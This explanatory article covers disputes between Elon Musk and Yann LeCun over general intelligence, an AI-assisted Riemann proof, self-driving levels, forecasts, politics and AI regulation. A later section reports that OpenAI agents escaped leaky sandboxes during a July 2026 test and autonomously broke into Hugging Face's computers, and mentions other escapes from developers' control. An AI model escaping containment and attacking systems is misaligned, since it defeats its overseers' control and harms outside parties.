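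Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Analytics Insight quoted him as saying that a general system must, in theory, be "capable of learning anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)". It need not already be good at everything. On this definition, a person who plays chess badly still has general intelligence because they could learn to play it well. Hassabis said that human brains and large AI models both qualify because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation with definite steps.

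LeCun replied, "I object to the use of 'general' to mean 'human level'", and repeated that humans are extremely specialized. Crypto India Magazine's *Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun Clash* quotes this reply and Musk's short post siding with Hassabis. The Federal's *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash over meaning of 'general intelligence'* and Benzinga also reported Musk's post. Musk gave no argument for siding with Hassabis.

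Much of the dispute was about the meaning of a word, though the two researchers also cared about different things. Hassabis was describing what a system could learn with no limit on time or data. A machine that needed a million years of practice to learn to drive would satisfy his definition, and LeCun's 20-hours argument is about that inefficiency. But LeCun's view that human intelligence is a collection of specialties creates a difficulty for him, because a machine that lacks one of them may simply have different specialties. He can still use driving to test whether AI has reached human level, but not to rank minds on a single scale.

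Hassabis disagreed with Musk on timing. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 he said current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, and that he and LeCun each said LLMs were not a path to human-level intelligence. Musk told the same gathering that AI would be smarter than all of humanity by 2030, according to Andhrajyothy. Hassabis sounded more optimistic later in the year, when he said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, according to The Decoder. The singularity is the point at which AI begins to improve itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows.

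### The remarks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs.

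Musk reacted on Sunday: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." The English wording comes from *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog. According to *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum copy of a Ticker News item, Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a science presenter and former professional poker player. Neither is a strong source, but Andhrajyothy printed the same statement in Telugu.

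On the same day, Wang, LeCun's former boss at Meta, posted that "superintelligence is arriving". He compared the achievement with the atomic bomb, which he called "a homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis, according to *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He also warned that people might lose control of such systems.

In Andhrajyothy's Telugu version, LeCun wrote sarcastically that he had learned something that day: we have superintelligence but still no Level 5 self-driving cars, which could drive unsupervised anywhere a person could. He brought up the 17-year-old and the 20 hours again, and added that today's robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without training, and that it was better not to mention cats. Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*, quotes him in French as calling an AI that still can't drive "une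 drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence.

#### Which post LeCun was answering

Andhrajyothy presents LeCun's remark as a response to Musk. Imperatrice contrasts it with Wang's post, and the French podcast Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* describes LeCun as skeptical of both men. Musk and Wang both posted on 22 November, and articles about LeCun's remark began to appear the next day, so the dates don't show whether he was responding to Musk, Wang or both.

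LeCun's wording fits Musk slightly better than Wang. Musk said superintelligence "has arrived", and LeCun's joke was that we already have it, whereas Wang said it was on its way. Musk also sells cars and had promised Level 5. But LeCun uses the driving comparison with all kinds of audiences, so it doesn't show that he had Musk in mind. He had reason to answer Wang too. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) reported that LeCun had called Wang "inexperienced" in January. LeCun's target remains unconfirmed, and he may have been mocking a claim that many people were making that weekend.

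No reply from Musk has been found. Andhrajyothy calls the episode a debate, but the only Musk post it quotes is the one it presents LeCun as answering. It also reports, though not as a reply to LeCun, that Musk had recently said Tesla's cars could manage with their existing AI4 chip and that the new AI5 chip was for its humanoid robot, Optimus. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) quotes a different Musk post from that Sunday, about how SpaceX would use superintelligence, and mentions no exchange with LeCun.

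### How much the mathematics proves

The Riemann proof was the most famous of a series of results. In July 2026 Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which dated from 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space around each point. Under the conjecture, any such map can be reversed if its determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere. The counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place, so nobody can work back from that place to a single starting point (Fortune, 2026). In August Alpöge announced a result about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude. Quanta Magazine quoted a geometer who found the paper very badly written.

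People still contributed a good deal. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argued that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, had guided the work for months, and that AI could not have found the proof alone. Marcus wrote that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the human. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also found that people were still choosing the problems and suggesting the first strategies.

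Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit. He wrote that he had steered the work toward combining two ideas from a simplified setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". His example was a step that uses theta lifts, which carry a function from one symmetrical setting to another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X of these lifts, an idea that Alpöge thought would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage. Marcus is right that this was a collaboration, but Claude did more than carry out instructions.

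None of this is superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check each answer and the system can keep trying until one is right. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the same methods to work for anything that people can definitely test. That would include much of programming and engineering, but not every field has such clear tests.

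LeCun's joke about cars also has a weakness, because driving isn't obviously an intellectual task. He could answer that engineering certainly is one, and that a superintelligent engineer ought to be able to design a Level 5 car. But a company would need time to build and test such a car, so its absence two days after the proof was hardly informative. If AI became better than the best engineers and Level 5 cars still didn't exist several years later, LeCun's point would be much stronger.

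### Driverless cars in late 2026

Engineers grade self-driving systems from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road, and at Level 3 the person may look away but must take over when asked. A Level 4 car needs nobody to supervise it or take over but works only in certain areas or conditions, while a Level 5 car has no such limits.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was already carrying paying passengers in driverless Level 4 taxis in Phoenix and San Francisco when LeCun answered Musk in March 2024. It has since expanded to more American cities. "Fully autonomous, reliable self-driving" thus existed in a few places when LeCun wrote that it didn't, though he was right that Tesla didn't have it and that no company had cars that could drive themselves everywhere.

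Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car to monitor it. Andhrajyothy describes the company's latest vehicle, the Cybercab, as Level 4. The level indicates where a car is designed to drive without supervision, not how safe it is or how often it needs help.

Musk's predicted dates for self-driving cars have been wrong for a decade. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. In 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. He was also confident of reaching Level 5 in 2021, according to Andhrajyothy, but that goal is now almost five years late.

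On 22 November 2026, according to the Ticker item that srmanuel copied, Musk claimed a 25-fold safety improvement for version 15 of Tesla's driving software and linked this, too, to the singularity. The item gives no baseline, so the comparison could be with the previous version, an average driver or an older Tesla without the software.

LeCun's remark combines two tests, whether Level 5 cars exist and whether a machine can learn to drive in 20 hours. A company that trained its cars on billions of hours of driving might pass the first test without passing the second. Waymo's progress therefore counts against LeCun's doubts about whether autonomous cars work, but much less against his argument about how efficiently AI learns.

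### Scoring the predictions

| Prediction | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human (March 2024) | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Musk: AI smarter than the smartest human (April 2024) | April 2026 | Missed |
| Musk: Tesla at Level 5 | End of 2021 | Missed |
| Musk: AI smarter than all humans combined (March 2024) | 2029 | Not due, and too vague to score |
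| LeCun: "No" to Musk's forecast for 2025 (March 2024) | End of 2025 | Correct |
| LeCun: LLMs are not capable of real reasoning | None | Wrong in the ordinary sense of "reasoning" |
| LeCun: LLMs use a fixed amount of computation per response (July 2025) | None | Wrong as reported |
| LeCun: AGI is decades away (April 2024) | Mid-2040s or later | Not due, but looks less likely than in 2024 |
| LeCun: LLMs will never reach human level (April 2024) | None | Open |

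In June 2026 Musk said that AI unequivocally smarter than humans in every way was "probably not more than a year or two away", according to NDTV. Both deadlines he had set in 2024, including the one for 2025, had passed by then, so he was implicitly conceding that AI had missed them. In November he announced that superintelligence was here. If he was right, his forecast for 2025 was less than a year late, which would be a good result for a prediction that many researchers had scorned. But the case for superintelligence rested heavily on mathematics, and earlier that month he had conceded that his own company's next model was not as good as a rival's.

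LeCun was right to say "No" in March 2024, but his wider claims about LLMs have held up less well. In the *Financial Times* interview he said that they were "not capable of planning" and "not capable of real reasoning". Claude supplied important parts of a proof in which a computer has checked every step, and such a proof is reasoning by any ordinary standard. Organizing such a long argument also takes some planning. LeCun could reply that "real" reasoning means something else, or that Claude's further training and tools make it more than an LLM. He would then need to define his terms in advance, because otherwise no result could count against his claims.

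In July 2025 LeCun said that LLMs lacked an understanding of the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. He added that they use a fixed amount of computation for each response, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). An LLM uses roughly the same amount of computation for each token. But reasoning models, which companies were already selling, write out more intermediate steps for harder questions before they answer, so the amount per response varies a great deal. LeCun may have meant the amount per token, which would have been mostly correct.

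French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported from the VivaTech conference in Paris that LeCun has since accepted that LLMs are superhuman at translation and some coding, but still insists that they offer no path to human-level intelligence. His list of exceptions has also grown to include bar exams and Olympiads. His position is consistent, because he never claimed that LLMs would fail at everything, and none of these sources quotes him predicting that AI couldn't prove a famous conjecture. But it means that success in one more field is unlikely to change his mind. A machine that learned to drive in 20 hours presumably would, and he deserves credit for offering such a concrete test.

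Like LeCun, other forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics. A week before the announcement, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035, and in July their estimate had been in the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz. Musk's expectation of rapid progress was more accurate than LeCun's or the Metaculus users' expectations, although his dates were too early. If AI passes the smartest humans in 2028, Musk's forecast will have been about two or three years too early, and LeCun's "decades" will have been at least sixteen years too long.

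#### Claims too vague to score

Musk's forecast that AI will be smarter than all humans combined has no obvious test. "Smarter" could refer to the number of problems AI solves, the speed of its work or the value of what it produces, and each would give a different date. Musk has also moved the deadline. He gave 2029 in March 2024, 2030 at Davos, and within about five years in June 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years*. Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) pointed out that nobody agrees on what "smarter than humans" means. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Axios that the real mistake was to think of AI systems as similar to people at all.

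LeCun told *The Wall Street Journal* that LLMs were not as smart as a house cat, TechSpot reported. This comparison has the same defect, because the ranking depends entirely on which skills count. Cats are better than LLMs at jumping onto a shelf but worse at proving theorems. LeCun's denial that general intelligence exists is a proposal about how to use a word, so it can't be true or false as a forecast.

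An LLM that did everything a person can do would refute LeCun's claim that LLMs will "never" reach human level, but no number of failures could confirm it. On 30 November, ten days after Alpöge's announcement, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that LeCun still believed training on text alone could never produce human-level intelligence. This narrower claim is easier to defend but less relevant to current models, many of which no longer learn from text alone.

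## Politics, conduct on X and AI regulation

LeCun has also attacked Musk's politics and his behavior on X, and the two disagree about whether governments should restrain AI. Musk builds AI but says it could wipe out humanity. LeCun thinks this danger is science fiction and that warning about it does harm.

### LeCun's list of June 2024

LeCun's fullest criticism of Musk is a post of 2 June 2024 headed "My opinion of @elonmusk", which Entireweb reproduces in part. LeCun praised Musk's cars, rockets, solar energy systems and satellites in the post, and wrote that he also liked Musk's positions on open source and patents. Tesla had promised in 2014 not to sue anyone who used its patents in good faith.

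LeCun then turned to his disagreements with Musk, including Musk's treatment of scientists. According to Global Village Space's *Yann LeCun Criticizes Elon Musk’s Treatment of Scientists*, he meant that Musk's companies were secretive and kept researchers from publishing. The site is a weak source, but the explanation fits LeCun's other posts that week. In 2026, LeCun made a different complaint to CNBC, that Musk had behaved badly toward xAI's team.

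LeCun also accused Musk of "blatantly false predictions", giving as examples "AGI next year", "1 million robotaxis by 2020" and "AGI will kill us all, lets pause". He called them counterproductive and "also illegal in some cases". He was probably thinking of securities law, since Musk had made the robotaxi forecast to investors. But American law protects company forecasts, so investors suing over this one would have had to show both that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that Musk knew the forecast was false.

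LeCun's third example, "will kill us all", exaggerates Musk's view. Musk has usually described catastrophe as a risk and a good outcome as more likely.

### Conspiracy theories and Anthony Fauci

LeCun had good grounds for complaining about conspiracy theories. In October 2022, days after buying Twitter, Musk shared a false story about the attack on Paul Pelosi, husband of the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi, and later deleted the post. In November 2023 he endorsed a post claiming that Jewish communities promoted hatred of white people. He apologized about two weeks later and said it might be the worst thing he had ever posted.

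Musk says he bought Twitter to protect free speech, and X lets users attach corrections to false posts, including his own. Protecting free speech is a reason to let other people post what they like, but it doesn't explain why he spreads false stories himself.

LeCun's employer, Meta, was open to a similar objection. Marcus, who agreed with LeCun about the conspiracy theories, thought that being "a scientist on Meta's payroll" should count against him. For years, critics had blamed Facebook for spreading false stories, and in January 2025 Meta dropped its outside fact-checkers in the United States in favor of user corrections like those on X. But LeCun didn't set Facebook's rules, and his complaint was about what Musk personally posted.

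Musk and LeCun disagreed about Anthony Fauci, who directed the US government's institute for infectious diseases until 2022. On 3 June 2024, Fauci testified to a congressional committee about the Covid-19 pandemic. Musk, who had earlier called for his prosecution, asked on X why Democrats loved Fauci so much, Newsio reported. Musk unfollowed LeCun, who guessed that his defense of Fauci was the reason. LeCun wrote that wanting Fauci imprisoned was "pretty high up on the scale of anti-science a–holery".

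Musk had given his reasons in December 2022, when he claimed that Fauci had lied to Congress and funded research that killed millions of people. Lying to Congress is a crime, so asking prosecutors to investigate a scientist for it is not necessarily an attack on science. But Fauci denied the accusation, and nobody had shown that research he funded caused the pandemic, so Musk was stating a disputed theory as fact, as LeCun had accused him of doing.

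### Trump, DOGE and research funding

LeCun had criticized Musk's politics before Musk endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. Musk then spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump and other Republicans. He said he was worried about free speech, illegal immigration, and excessive regulation and spending. From January to May 2025 he led the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, which Trump had created to cut federal spending and staff.

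One of the administration's first attempts to cut science spending was a limit on overhead. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, pays universities for experiments and adds a percentage for buildings, equipment and administration. In February 2025 it said it would cap this addition at 15%. Musk supported the cap and complained on X that rich universities were taking 60% of research money for overhead.

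Musk had misunderstood the percentage, and his figure greatly overstated what universities were taking. If an experiment costs $100,000 and the university's overhead rate is 60%, the NIH pays $160,000, of which overhead is 37.5%. In 2023, overhead made up about $9 billion of the $35 billion that the NIH spent on grants, or roughly a quarter. Under the new limit, the NIH would have paid $115,000 for the same experiment, and the university would have had to find the other $45,000 or do less research. It is fair to ask whether universities with large endowments should pay more themselves. A federal court blocked the limit.

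In March 2025 LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that the United States seemed set on destroying its public research funding, and he advised European governments on how to attract American scientists. He was criticizing the whole administration, and Musk's share of the responsibility is hard to establish. The NIH issued the limit on overhead, and in May, the month Musk left the administration, the White House proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half.

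Musk's main argument for DOGE was the national debt. He repeated it to his biographer Walter Isaacson in October 2026, saying that the government now spends more on interest than on defense, according to Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He had promised in 2024 to cut at least $2 trillion. When he left, DOGE claimed to have saved about $175 billion, but total federal spending rose that year.

Musk has since lost faith in the project. In a September 2025 podcast, which The Singju Post transcribed, he called his time in Washington "a hell of a side quest" and the government "basically unfixable". According to The Singju Post's notes on another interview, he explained in December why he wouldn't do it again. He told Isaacson that cuts fail because a powerful group defends every wasteful program, and that only higher productivity from AI and robots can solve the debt problem.

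This helps LeCun's case, because if the country needs new technology to pay its debts, research is one of the worst places to save money. Musk did not concede LeCun's point, however, since he was giving up on cutting budgets rather than defending research.

### The pause letter and SB 1047

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The institute called on laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused.

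Musk signed the letter. LeCun said he disagreed with its premise, and argued the following month that governments should regulate products, not research. In his view, halting research would also delay the discoveries that make AI safer.

People who took the danger seriously opposed the pause too. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*, reported that Hinton, who had left Google to warn about AI, expected the research to move to China. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called pausing a "collective action problem", meaning that no company wants to stop unless its rivals do. Musk admitted at the VivaTech conference in June 2023 that he hadn't expected anyone to agree and had wanted to state his view "for the record".

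California's bill SB 1047 covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose carelessness led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

Musk backed the bill on 26 August 2024. He called the decision difficult and said he had supported regulating AI for more than 20 years, like other products that could endanger the public. His support is somewhat more credible because the bill would probably have covered xAI's own models.

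LeCun thought the bill would stop companies from releasing powerful models openly, as Meta did with Llama, and would badly damage research and start-ups that relied on them. Anyone who downloads such a model can cheaply remove its safeguards, but the original developer would have remained responsible for most modified copies. His worry was reasonable, although the bill exempted small developers and required reasonable care, not a guarantee against misuse. LeCun also worked for Meta, one of the companies with the most to lose. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them.

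### Warning about AI while building it

LeCun's parody of the xAI job advertisement has a boss who says his employees' work "will kill everyone and must be stopped or paused". SiliconANGLE interpreted this as an accusation of hypocrisy. The dates make the accusation more serious, because Musk had registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the pause letter came out. A new company with no model close to GPT-4 would have lost nothing from the six-month pause and could have used it to catch up.

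That suggests a possible selfish motive for Musk but doesn't prove one. He had been warning about AI for years before he owned a company that could gain from a pause. According to Huxiu, he said in an interview on 1 December 2026 that he had helped found OpenAI because he feared Google would lose control of AI. Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "speciesist" for putting humans first.

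Musk defends xAI by arguing that AI is coming whatever he does. He told Isaacson that no individual could stop the global competition, so he could only watch or take part, and that taking part might let him correct the technology's course. He had said much the same to *The Economist* in July 2026. Wallstreetcn reported that the interviewer asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. He said yes, and that people could only reduce the chance of a bad outcome.

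The rocket is a poor comparison for his decision. A passenger risks his own life, while an AI company would be imposing the risk on everyone, including people who never agreed to it. Boarding also doesn't make an explosion more likely, whereas another well-funded competitor may speed up the race. Every laboratory can say that it can't stop the race because the others would carry on without it, but if they all act on that belief, they create the race.

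Taking part could still be justified if it made AI safer, but xAI's record gives little sign of that, and the scandal over Grok's images suggests the opposite. SpaceX also rents chips to Google, the company whose power over AI Musk says he wanted to limit.

Musk has one practical proposal that depends on being an insider. Wallstreetcn reported that he wants the leading companies to meet every week or two to discuss safety and to examine one another's models before release. He argued that government officials lack the technical knowledge to do this and that competitors have a strong incentive to look for faults. Competitors might also delay a rival's product for commercial reasons, or go easy on each other to get the same treatment. LeCun's charge of hypocrisy would be weaker if Musk first let competitors test Grok in this way.

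### Their views on extinction in late 2026

LeCun has hardly changed his opinion of the danger from AI. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). By May 2026 he was also saying that such fears were "extremely destructive" and were harming teenagers' mental health (Axios, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*).

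In an interview published on 1 October, LeCun said he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), combines two of his answers. In the article, "zero concerns" refers to recent incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' control, though he dismissed both dangers. He mainly criticised Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, whom he called "deluded", and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Both had warned about AI while selling it, as Musk does.

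The best-known of those incidents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed OpenAI for "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained them. He was right that better isolation could have prevented the break-in. But leaky sandboxes don't explain why the agents attacked another company once they got out, and Forlini described the hacking as autonomous.

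The incident also creates a problem for LeCun's view that governments should regulate products and leave research alone. The agents did the damage during a test, before OpenAI had sold them to anyone. If the cause was careless containment, as LeCun believes, a rule requiring laboratories to contain their experiments properly would address it, but that rule would regulate research.

LeCun came closer to accepting such rules in Seoul on 12 October. Park's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026) reported him as saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Aviation regulators, though, approve an engine's design before it carries any passengers, without waiting to see how an airline uses its planes. SB 1047 would not have required state approval before a release, so in that respect it was milder than the aviation system LeCun chose as his comparison.

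LeCun also argued in Seoul that current AI isn't intelligent enough to control humanity, and that it improves gradually in many separate fields, so no all-powerful system can appear suddenly. His point about current AI doesn't answer Musk, who is worried about future systems. His second argument is better, because gradual progress would give people time to notice problems and fix them. However, he accepts that in mathematics and software, unlike in other fields, AI does more than reproduce what people already know. AI companies need those skills to build better AI, so progress there could speed up progress elsewhere.

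Musk's estimate of the risk is less precise than the headlines suggest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported that in October 2024 he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at perhaps "10% to 20%", which could include disasters short of extinction. Fong wrote in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* that Musk told *The Economist* there was a 10% to 20% chance of annihilation. According to Wallstreetcn, the interviewer mentioned the figure and Musk did not dispute it. Musk has not shown how he arrived at it, and LeCun has no calculation behind his near-certainty either.

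In his latest known statement on the subject, an interview with *Tablet* magazine on 1 December 2026, Musk said that civilization was at its highest point so far but that a world war could set it back, or a superintelligence could get out of control and kill everyone or nearly everyone. He put the probability of this at "not zero", according to ifeng's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti also reported the warning. The milder wording doesn't show that Musk has become less worried, because he used almost the same words in 2024 alongside an estimate of 10% to 20%.

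The two men also differ on how to make advanced AI safe. LeCun wants systems that plan with a world model to have built-in limits that make them reject any action they predict will hurt people. These limits protect people only if the system predicts harm correctly and its designers have defined harm well enough.

Musk told Isaacson that an AI should seek the truth and be curious about the universe, because it would then find humanity too interesting to destroy. He doubts that people could control a system far more intelligent than they are, and compared their future position to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve. But people have destroyed much of the forest chimpanzees live in despite studying them with great interest, so an AI's interest in humanity might not protect it.

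Musk also told Isaacson that an AI trained on many stories about machines destroying humanity might learn to behave that way, and he wanted the industry to offer more hopeful ones. LeCun has complained for years about how stories of AI destroying humanity affect people, and Musk has been one of the best-known people telling them.
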